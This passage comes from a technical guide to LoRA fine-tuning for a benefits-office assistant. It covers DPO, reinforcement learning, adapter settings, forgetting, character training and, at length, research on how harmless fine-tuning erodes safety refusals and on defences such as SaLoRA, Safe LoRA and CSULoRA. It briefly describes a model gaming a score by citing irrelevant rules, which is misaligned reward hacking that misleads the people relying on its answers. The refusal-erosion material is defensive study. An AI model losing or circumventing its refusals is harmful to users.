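At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer e⁴ (about 55) times more likely and the rejected one e⁶ (about 400) times less likely, the bracket is 10 and, with β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best model under that penalty gives each answer a probability of π₀(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x), where r is the answer's reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(x). Both answers respond to the same request, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels Z(x) and leaves β times the bracket. Because only the difference counts, the loss can fall even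 if the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Developers often add a little supervised loss on the preferred answers to prevent this.

In reinforcement learning, a program can score the model's answers in place of a reward model. The version Schulman used samples several answers to each problem, subtracts the average score from each answer's score, and makes the above-average answers more likely. This suits tasks with a checkable result and many ways of reaching it, such as working out an entitlement from a year of payslips. The model has to succeed sometimes, because it learns nothing from a batch of answers that all score zero. It will also learn whatever the score rewards, so if the office gave full marks for four headings and a genuine rule number, the model could earn them by citing any genuine rule under those headings, even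 an irrelevant one.

The office can provide examples of the output it wants, so it uses supervised training. It might add DPO later if staff consistently prefer one way of explaining a benefit refusal to another.

### How LoRA compares with full training

Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with training all the weights, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using one dataset of general instructions and one of reasoning. Its supervised experiments used ranks from 1 to 512. Schulman searched for the best learning rate (the step size at each update) for each condition, since a rate that suits full training would make LoRA look worse than it is. He measured loss instead of benchmark scores, which makes small differences easier to see.

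High-rank LoRA learned almost exactly as fast as full training. Lower-rank LoRA learned at the same speed at first, then continued to improve more slowly, with the slowdown starting sooner at smaller ranks.

Schulman explains this in terms of capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. A model's loss on text is typically about 1 bit per token, and the total loss over a first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. If the office's 3,000 answers average 100 tokens, they contain about 300,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, which can store roughly 6 million bits, so even that should be enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* therefore recommends, as a rough rule, using at least as many adapter weights as there are answer tokens. The estimate is crude because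 learning a pattern takes less information than memorising every example. Schulman says he can't yet predict exactly when LoRA will start to underperform.

The same count explains why small ranks are enough for reinforcement learning. Schulman used about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that came to about 320,000 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter matched full training. Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, and the reward curves for the adapter and full training also matched.

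The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than the number of adapter weights. Each layer of a model has attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the layer's weights. A rank-256 adapter on only the attention matrices had 250 million weights and did worse than a rank-128 adapter on only the MLP matrices, which had 240 million.

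LoRA also performed worse than full fine-tuning with large batches (a batch is the set of examples used for each update). The gap grew with batch size, and raising the rank didn't close it. Schulman suspects that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer can usually avoid the problem.

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full training. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, though very short runs seemed to favour about 15. Schulman has no adequate theory to explain this factor. LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds as much arithmetic as full training, because it skips the step that computes a change for every base weight.

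LoRA clearly does worse than full training on very large datasets. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, after full training and 22.4% after LoRA training at rank 256, about what full training had reached after 4 billion tokens. On a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, LoRA at rank 256 matched full training, at 49.8% against 49.7%, while rank 16 reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

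Results on commercial tasks are close to Schulman's, but a little less favourable to LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues trained nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of four customers. Full training matched or beat LoRA on validation loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full training's improvement. For the benefits office, being able to remove the adapter matters more than the remaining 2%.

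### Settings for the benefits adapter

These are reasonable starting values for the office:

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices adapted | All | Attention alone did worse for both Schulman and Biderman and colleagues |
| Rank | 32 | O'Neill and colleagues found that gains stopped near 64, and that 32 cost at most 0.003 nats |
| Scaling, γ = α/r | α = 32, so γ = 1 | Schulman and O'Neill and colleagues both used α = 32 |
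| Learning rate | Try 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 | Published best values differ |
| Batch size | 16 | LoRA does better with small batches |
| Passes over the data | At most two | Validation loss rises after about two |

The learning rate deserves most of the tuning effort. O'Neill and colleagues found 0.001 best at every model size, about 33 times their best rate for full training. Biderman and colleagues usually found the best rate between 0.00005 and 0.0005. Scaling may explain part of the difference. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which multiplies the adapter's output by 2, while O'Neill and colleagues multiplied it by 0.5 at their usual rank of 64. A learning rate copied from another recipe without its α and rank may therefore be badly wrong. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best rate stays roughly constant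 across ranks under some combinations of scaling and starting values, and falls as the rank rises under others.

Setting the learning rate too high does more damage than setting it slightly too low. At 0.003, 38 of the runs by O'Neill and colleagues ended no better than the untrained model. They also found that, at 0.001, a rate that declined over the run did better than a constant one in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.045 nats, so the office uses a declining rate.

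Tuning the learning rate is also a better use of time than trying newer kinds of adapter. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that researchers had tuned the learning rate in fewer than 30% of the papers it surveyed. It also found that, with proper tuning, the best results from plain LoRA and nine LoRA variants were within 1 to 2% of each other.

### Whether LoRA protects old abilities

An adapter that answers benefit questions well can still make the model worse at other tasks, which researchers call forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of commonsense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully trained model averaged 41.4% and a rank-64 LoRA averaged 50.9%. Raising the rank let the LoRA learn more but weakened its protection against forgetting. After 16 passes over a maths dataset, a rank-256 LoRA scored 56.7%, close to the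 55.9% from full training.

A model that has changed less will forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) made that comparison and found that LoRA still forgot less, although at high learning rates it could forget more. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no such benefit in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With equal learning, the model trained with LoRA gave wrong answers to 50.4% of the medical questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 46.5% after full training. On three other question sets, the two methods differed by at most about 1.5 points.

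*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) convincingly explains part of the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues had compared LoRA and full training only at the learning rate where each learned the new task best. Liu and colleagues repeated the maths experiment on Llama 2 7B with a range of rates, and also trained GPT-2 on several tasks. On GPT-2, for every saved LoRA model, they found a model produced by full training that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The 7B results were consistent with this. Full training at a lower learning rate can therefore provide much of LoRA's apparent protection against forgetting.

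Plain LoRA is still a good choice of adapter. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. Developers can also reduce forgetting by penalising changes that matter for the model's old abilities. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained with plain LoRA lost a substantial amount of its old ability, and adding such a penalty reduced that drop by about 4 percentage points.

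The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised training when both did equally well on the new task. They trace forgetting to how far the model's answers on the new task move from the base model's, and reinforcement learning moves them less because it reinforces answers the model already gives.

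The benefits office shouldn't count on LoRA to preserve any model behaviour the office hasn't tested. If two learning rates produce equally good answers on claims, the office should choose the lower rate and then check both versions of the model on ordinary requests.

### Picking a checkpoint

With 3,000 examples in batches of 16, one pass takes about 188 updates. The office saves a checkpoint (a copy of the adapter) every 47 updates, which gives it eight to choose from after two passes. It computes each checkpoint's loss on the 300 validation requests, then has staff read the answers from the three with the lowest loss.

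Reading the answers is necessary because loss is an imperfect guide to their quality. O'Neill and colleagues found that, for a given model, dataset and recipe, checkpoints with lower validation loss tended to give answers that were judged better, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. At the weaker end of that range, a checkpoint with slightly worse loss could easily give better answers. Across model families, loss didn't reliably rank quality.

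The usual sign of overfitting is that training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, this happened after about two passes through the training data. Further passes didn't improve the judged quality of the answers, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Adding new examples lowered the loss but didn't make more passes worthwhile.

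Staff can also see overfitting in the answers:

- The adapter replies to "thanks, that's all" with a rule and a deadline.
- It cites paragraph 4.2 for most rent questions, whatever the retrieved text contains.
- It repeats a name or phrase from a training letter.
- It does well on familiar subjects and badly on overpayments, which it never saw in training.

Editing the guidance is a simple way to catch the second fault. If staff change 28 days to 21 in the retrieved paragraph and the adapter still answers 31 May, it has memorised the rule.

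Some damage from repetition doesn't show up until someone trains the adapter again. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained adapters for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the model's own correct maths solutions. One adapter was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both scored about 95% on new problems. Sheikh then trained each adapter for one pass on everyday instructions unrelated to maths. The adapter trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. A third adapter was trained on the same 579 problems just as often, but with a different solution each time. It lost no accuracy, so the harm came from repeating the solutions, not the problems.

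Merging the fragile adapter into the model and then training a new one avoided the loss in that test, though not in a harsher one. The result concerns reasoning the model already had, and varied solutions didn't protect an artificial skill that was new to it. Still, when the office has new examples, it would be safer to train a new adapter on the whole dataset than to continue training the old one.

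### Training a character

The office's examples teach the adapter what to do in the situations staff listed. Character training tries to give a model a consistent manner and values that carry over to other situations. For instance, an office might want an assistant that is patient and candid with every claimant.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method and used it to train 11 personas, from humorous to deliberately malicious, in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. They then trained a rank-64 LoRA using DPO, with the larger model's answers as preferred and the other model's as rejected. They set β to 0.1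 and added a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

The partly trained model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Maiya and colleagues trained a second LoRA on these 12,000 texts and merged it with the first, to add details of the character that were missing from the short constitution.

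To test whether the persona was more than a role, they added instructions to 500 prompts telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then tested whether a separate classifier could identify the persona from the answer. Models given a persona only through instructions often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models kept theirs more reliably. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply of a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for Llama with both stages of training and 0.79 with DPO alone.

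These tests measure whether a style persists, which is easier to show than whether a model holds to its values under pressure. The model that judged the answers' coherence had also written the preferred answers. Maiya and colleagues report no loss of general ability, but a persona devoted to human flourishing lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 54.7% to 47.9%. An office that trains a kind persona should check whether the model has become less accurate.

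*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained character carries over to new kinds of task. The intended character would take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100, but would still gamble when the odds were good enough. The model in training wrote answers to open-ended situations, and the LoRA learned to match the probabilities from a frozen copy that had the constitution in its prompt. Training never included the test's format, a menu of options with stated odds.

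Dhoot and colleagues changed the test's format, for example by burying the decision in a longer piece of work. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models then made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained on the original menu. The menu-trained models often kept to their training template even when there was no menu, much like an overfitted benefits adapter. On two Gemma models, however, ordinary training on the menu worked as well as character training or better, so the advantage depends on the model.

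The wording of the constitution mattered in all four models. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than procedures for handling risky decisions. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards after training, which was unintended.

Later training can override a model's character. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), 180,000 tokens of conflicting examples cancelled the effect of 50 to 190 million tokens of documents describing the wanted motivation. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The constitution delayed the bad behaviour at best. Even harmless training can erode a character, as *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found in a single run on a 32-billion-parameter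 model. If the office trains a patient, candid model to use its four-line format, it has to test the model's character again afterwards.

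## How a task adapter weakens safety training, and how to limit the loss

Training on the benefits office's 3,000 examples could make the assistant more willing to carry out harmful requests, even though the examples contain nothing harmful and 150 of them are refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful responses more often after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The increase was smaller than after training on harmful data.

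### The size of the loss

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent the effect is. They trained LoRA adapters for two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly, leaving out all safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They saved 150 checkpoints, including those from a follow-up experiment. They tested each one on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, which range from insults to terrorism, and used another model to judge whether the answers gave substantial help.

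The harmful-compliance rate rose substantially in every combination, and further passes through the data either raised it again or left it about the same. The size of the increase varied between runs that should have been equivalent. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Repeating the test on the same trained model also changed the result, because word selection is partly random. One model responded with a reprimand to a user who wanted insults about Asian students, then supplied them when asked again. An office that trains one adapter and tests it once could easily get a low rate by chance and wrongly conclude that its training method is safe.

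Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their download links lead to the plain pretrained versions, which makes the study weaker evidence about aligned models. A pretrained model may fail to carry out a harmful request because it is bad at following requests. Some of the increase could therefore come from the models learning to answer rather than losing refusals.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, avoided this problem by starting with chat models. They trained LoRA adapters on Alpaca for one pass, put harmful requests to each model, and used a classifier to count the unsafe answers:

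| Model | Before training | After LoRA, rank 16 | After LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 71.7% |

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca in *Safe LoRA*, and report that it failed to refuse 86.67% of harmful requests. They made five passes over the data instead of one, used different requests, and counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure. GPT-4 graded the same answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, which means many of the answers can't have been very harmful. With Llama 3 8B and a suitable learning rate, failures increased by only about 3 percentage points.

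The dataset also matters, and its effect depends on the model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on only 100 school maths problems. On the same 1-to-5 scale, but with a different judge, the harmfulness score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 1.24 to 3.63. The score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.10. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also found that harmless data reduced safety only with some datasets and settings.

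The loss is therefore real but hard to predict. The open models in these experiments have at most 13 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much safety a current model would lose. Companies that train models for customers may also add their own safeguards. When Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's training service on GPT-4o-mini, the model then complied with a smaller share of harmful requests.

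### Why refusals weaken

#### The first words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) attributes much of the loss to changes in the first few tokens of the answer. A model usually refuses after opening with "I cannot" and answers after opening with "Answer:". In the benefits office's training set, 2,400 of the 3,000 examples use the four-line format and so open in much the same way.

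The model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose only two openings matter in the reply to a harmful request, and the base model gives "I" a probability of 95% and "Answer:" 5%, or odds of 19 to 1. If training raises the score of "Answer:" by 4 and leaves the score of "I" unchanged, the odds fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to 0.35 to 1. The probability of "I" is now 26%, even though no training example contained a harmful request.

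This would help explain an earlier finding, cited by Fraser and colleagues, that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or maths formats do the most damage. The office can also check the explanation on its own model by comparing the probability of a refusal's opening words with the adapter on and off.

It should also check whether its software forces every answer to begin with a heading, because that may prevent the model from starting a refusal. It would be safer to let the model write first and add the headings afterwards.

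#### Directions inside the model

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of the original Llama 2 7B Chat to recognise harmful requests paired with safe responses. When they applied the same classifiers to the LoRA-trained model, accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. They concluded that the adapter had altered the features that trigger refusals.

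The fall in accuracy shows that the features moved, but a classifier trained on the new activations might still find them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports this, reporting that harmless training leaves the internal representation of safety in place but disturbs the late MLP matrices, which help turn that representation into a refusal. The activations would then still differ between harmful and harmless requests, but the difference would not lead to a refusal.

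Both accounts suggest protecting a small set of directions in the activations, but those directions probably serve other functions too. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping regions, with no linear region exclusive to the harmful ones.

#### Overlap with the weights behind refusals

If ordinary requests use some of the same weights as refusals, training on ordinary requests will change those weights. Li and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that harmless prompts activate the safety-related part of a weight matrix with a strength of at least γ. The overlap between that part and the training update is then greater than γσ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the gradient of the training loss (roughly, its strength in its weakest direction). This bound is weak when σ is close to zero, which is possible in a large matrix.

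Filtering out the few unusual training examples whose updates conflict with safety may help, but the office shouldn't expect it to be enough. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that such examples are enough to cause the loss, but that it also happens without them. Springer and colleagues trained on 100 Alpaca examples that a gradient-based test had flagged as risky, and on 100 random ones. The flagged examples made the Llama model much more harmful than the random ones did with full training (3.70 compared with 1.76), but not with LoRA (1.18 compared with 1.31).

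#### How far training moves the model

A simpler explanation is that training changes the model too much. Hsu and colleagues report that a higher learning rate substantially reduced Llama 3's safety, but also badly damaged its usefulness. A higher rank, however, doesn't consistently make the model less safe. Li and colleagues found that going from rank 16 to rank 32 increased harm in one model and reduced it in three.

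The content of the answers probably matters more than the rank. In their follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. This caused far less harm than training it the same way on the human-written answers. On the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one pass but ended up slightly less safe than it started. This agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found, that ordinary forgetting depends on how far a model's answers move from the base model's. The doubt about pretrained models applies here too, because a model that learns only from its own answers doesn't get much better at following requests.

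#### The curvature account

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of why training that starts out harmless can damage safety later. They measure safety by the probability that the model gives to ideal safe responses. Near the starting weights, the loss of safety is approximately

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the change in the weights, and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the probabilities of those responses react to changes in each direction. The theory has three conditions:

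1. F is large in only a few directions, so safety is sensitive to those and barely affected by the rest.
2. The first training steps are almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions.
3. The training loss curves in a way that turns later steps towards them.

In a simplified example with two weights, x and y, safety depends only on x, and the training loss is −y − cxy, where c is a small positive constant. Both weights start at zero, where the steepest way to reduce the loss is to increase y alone, which doesn't affect safety. Once y has grown, increasing x also reduces the loss, at a rate of about cy. After training for time t, y is about t and x is about ct²/2. If the safety loss is λx²/2, where λ measures how sensitive safety is to x, it is now about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The full theory has the same fourth-power growth, which could make a gradual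 decline in safety look like a sudden collapse.

The experiments support only part of this. Springer and colleagues found that F was concentrated in a few directions. They also put the actual weight changes into the formula. With full training, the resulting score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it didn't track harmfulness. They couldn't measure the third condition because it takes too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains a theoretical result about the early part of training.

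The Llama model they tested was no more harmful after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or maths problems, so they go too far in calling the damage unavoidable. Their theory is most useful as a warning that an update can start in a safe direction and still make the model unsafe.

### Protection before and during training

#### Safety examples and gentler settings

The easiest protection is to include harmful requests and good refusals in the training data. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety examples making up 3% of the data improved safety. In their own test of the method, which they call SafeInstr, they added only about ten safety examples to the roughly 50,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, or 0.02%. The trained model still failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests, compared with 86.67% without the safety examples. The test shows that ten examples are too few,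 but it doesn't contradict the earlier finding because it didn't try 3%.

The office's 150 refusals make up 5% of its data. They should cover more than benefit fraud, since an assistant that learns to refuse only fraud may still help with a threatening letter. The office should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a claimant asking what counts as hidden income, so the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a particular word appears.

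For ordinary examples, staff can start from the base model's draft and change only what is wrong. This keeps the training text closer to what the model would have written, which seemed to reduce the harm in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues. A lower learning rate and fewer passes should help too, though the model would do the task somewhat less well. These steps require no special software, so it makes sense to try them first.

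#### SaLoRA's fixed safety module

Li and colleagues designed SaLoRA to keep an adapter's output away from the directions that matter for refusals. In ordinary LoRA, the adapter adds BAx to the output of a matrix (leaving out the scaling constant). SaLoRA adds CBAx instead, where

C = I − UUᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The columns of U are the main directions in the frozen matrix's outputs when the model processes harmful requests and safe responses. Multiplying by UUᵀ gives the part of a vector that lies in those directions, so C removes that part and keeps the rest.

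The developer first runs about 300 harmful requests, paired with safe responses, through the model and records the outputs of each matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in these outputs, which form U. Li and colleagues kept 32 directions. They fixed C and trained only A and B. They chose starting values for A and B based on the task data, and adjusted W so that the model's initial behaviour didn't change. The developer needs the aligned model and the safety examples, but not the model's weights from before alignment.

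After training on Alpaca with SaLoRA, Llama 2 7B Chat gave unsafe answers 3.5% of the time at rank 16 and 4.4% at rank 32, compared with 23.7% and 31.7% with plain LoRA. On a separate set of commonsense tasks, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% at rank 16 and plain LoRA averaged 59.2%. Without its special starting values, SaLoRA did worse on those tasks than plain LoRA. Preparation took about seven minutes for a three-hour training run, and the finished adapter takes up twice the usual storage.

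Li and colleagues took the requests for building and testing C from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how well C protects against other kinds of harm. C also stays fixed during training. If the directions that matter for refusals shift as other layers change, as Springer and colleagues warn, C will still protect the old directions.

#### Safety token regularisation

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect the words of a refusal directly. They chose "I", "cannot" and "can't", and penalise the adapter for changing the raw scores of these tokens. The training loss becomes

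L = L_task + λ · (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ (ℓ_base − ℓ_adapted)²

where L_task is the ordinary loss, T is the number of tokens, and ℓ is the score of safety token k at position t, with the adapter off or on. If the base model gives "I" a score of 12 and the adapted model gives it 9, the squared difference is 9. With λ = 0.1, this adds 0.9 at that position, before averaging over the text.

The method needs no harmful examples and no second set of weights. The developer only has to also run the base model on each training example and choose λ on validation data. Bach and Tran trained on Alpaca with only "I" protected, and report unsafe-answer rates at ranks 16 and 32 of 2.9% and 0.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 3.1% and 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, about as good as SaLoRA's results. Their plain LoRA figures for Llama 3.1, 13.8% and 14.5%, are the ones Li and colleagues gave for another adapter method, so the improvement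 on that model is smaller than Bach and Tran's table suggests.

Bach and Tran also report better task performance. On commonsense tests at rank 32, their method averaged 67.5% and plain LoRA only 50.8%. Li and colleagues' plain LoRA, trained on the same dataset, scored 60.5% at that rank, so Bach and Tran's was probably poorly tuned. At rank 16, Bach and Tran's two scores were close, at 67.8% and 66.8%.

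The method can miss a fall in a token's probability. In the earlier example, training raised the score of "Answer:" and left the score of "I" unchanged, so the penalty would be zero even though the probability of "I" fell from 95% to 26%. The good results suggest that holding a few scores steady also limits changes in the rest of the model, but Bach and Tran say that constraints on tokens alone may not be enough.

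Other methods limit changes to token probabilities. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects the tokens most closely connected with safe behaviour and penalises changes in their probabilities, with a heavier penalty for more important tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* controls how far the probabilities can move at each position, so a developer can protect the opening of the answer most strongly. Protecting the opening could interfere with a task like the office's, where answers should open in a new way.

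### Correcting a finished adapter

The remaining methods change an adapter after training, so they also work on adapters that somebody else has trained. They need no training data, but they do need the model's weights from both before and after alignment. For each matrix, the developer computes

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

and treats V as a record of what alignment changed. Many open-weight models come in both versions. If the developer published only the aligned one, these methods won't work as described.

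#### Safe LoRA's projection

Hsu and colleagues build a projection matrix from V:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method replaces the adapter's update ΔW with PΔW, the part of ΔW that lies in the directions of V. It does this only in layers where the cosine similarity between ΔW and PΔW is low.

In two dimensions, suppose the safety direction is (1, 0) and the update is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the update onto the safety direction keeps the first number and sets the second to zero, giving (0.6, 0). The squared length falls from 1 to 0.36, so the update loses 64% of it, along with any task learning in the second direction.

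The cosine similarity in this example is 0.6. Hsu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.35 in their test on dialogue summaries, so Safe LoRA would have left this update unchanged. With an exact projection, any update below that threshold loses at least 88% of its squared length. The method therefore leaves most layers unchanged and removes most of the adapter's update in the others.

If V is square and invertible, P is the identity matrix, so the exact projection leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V, but it isn't a true projection because it also rescales the update. For example, if V had an overall size of 5, spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the formula would multiply the update by about 0.0012. The faster version did slightly better in their comparison, and some of its benefit may come simply from shrinking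 the adapter in the selected layers.

Safe LoRA reduced the failure rate of a Llama 2 7B Chat model trained on Alpaca from 86.67% to 6.67%, and the model's score for general conversation rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. When the model was instead trained on harmless dialogue summaries, Safe LoRA reduced failures from 9.7% to 3.9% with no loss of summary quality. Llama 3 8B gained much less, with failures falling from 7.3% to 7.0% and its summary score dropping from 49.0% to 47.6%. When Li and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to their own Alpaca-trained Llama 2 7B adapters, about 15% of the answers were still unsafe.

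Hsu and colleagues assume that V represents safety, but alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. If safety had its own directions, the updates from safety training and harmful training should overlap more with each other than either does with an update from useful training. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the safety and harmful updates were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar.

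SaLoRA and Safe LoRA also make opposite choices. In the two-dimensional example, SaLoRA would remove the safety direction and keep (0, 0.8), while Safe LoRA would keep (0.6, 0). The two methods find their directions in different ways, so both could be right. But both also shrink the update, so showing that the choice of direction matters would require comparing each method with just shrinking the adapter by the same amount.

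#### SPLoRA's removal of layers

Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, use the same projection to decide which parts of the adapter to delete. Their method, SPLoRA, first computes the distance between the original and projected updates in each layer:

d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖

It then subtracts the average distance from each distance and rescales the result by how widely the distances vary, to give each layer a score. The developer deletes the adapter from the ten layers with the highest scores. For the update (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 0.8. If this is one of the ten highest, the update becomes (0, 0).

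Doubling an update's size without changing its direction doubles its distance. The method therefore tends to delete the largest updates, which may also be the ones that improve task performance the most.

For Llama 2 7B Chat trained only on harmless Alpaca data, SPLoRA reduced the failure rate from 25.2% to 4.6%, and Safe LoRA reduced it to 7.4%. SPLoRA's deletions did not lower the score for similarity to the reference text, which was 24.6% with plain LoRA and 25.0% with SPLoRA. Ao and colleagues also report an average harmfulness of 0.79, which must be an error because the scale starts at 1.

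In tests on an adapter whose training data included some harmful examples, deleting ten of its layers left a failure rate of 6.9%. Deleting twenty left a rate of 8.6% and made the summaries worse, so a developer can't assume that deleting more of the adapter will make the model safer.

#### CSULoRA's closest safe update

CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, shrinks the suspicious parts of an update instead of deleting them. A weight matrix has input directions and output directions, and the method finds the main ones of each kind in V. It then splits the update into four blocks, according to whether the input side and the output side lie within those directions. It leaves the block that fits on both sides unchanged. For each of the others, it looks for a new block X that stays close to the original block X₀ without being too large, by minimising

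½‖X − X₀‖² + ½λ‖X‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives X − X₀ + λX = 0, so X = X₀/(1 + λ). The penalty λ is the block's squared size divided by the sum of the unchanged block's squared size and 5% of the whole update's squared size. Blocks that are large compared with the unchanged one therefore shrink the most. Finally, the method finds the closest matrix of the original rank, so the result is still an ordinary LoRA adapter.

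The two-dimensional example has only two blocks. The reference value is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41, and λ is 0.64/0.41, or about 1.56. The second number becomes 0.8/2.56, or about 0.31, so the corrected update is (0.6, 0.31). The correction keeps some of the learning that Safe LoRA's projection would discard.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method on a harder problem than the office's, with unsafe examples making up 5% of the training data. They measured the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, and its score on following detailed instructions, which was the task they had trained it for:

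| Adapter | Llama 3.2 3B: not refused | Llama 3.2 3B: task score | Gemma 3 4B: not refused | Gemma 3 4B: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SPLoRA | 52.3% | 81.2% | 50.2% | 86.8% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

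CSULoRA restored refusals on both models. On Llama it lost 3.8 of the 9.4 points that training had gained, and on Gemma it lost none. The older methods did much worse than in their own papers, except for Safe LoRA on Gemma. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran those methods mostly at their default settings, and Hsu and colleagues had already found that different models need different numbers of projected layers. A developer who applies one of these methods without tuning it could end up with hardly any protection.

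The experiment used one random seed and counted refusals by matching phrases, which is an unreliable way to judge safety. Seed differences like the nine points Fraser and colleagues found are too small to explain gaps of 40 or 50 points, but could change the ranking of methods with similar scores. CSULoRA also depends on V, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge may mix safety with other things the model learned during alignment.

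### The office's choice

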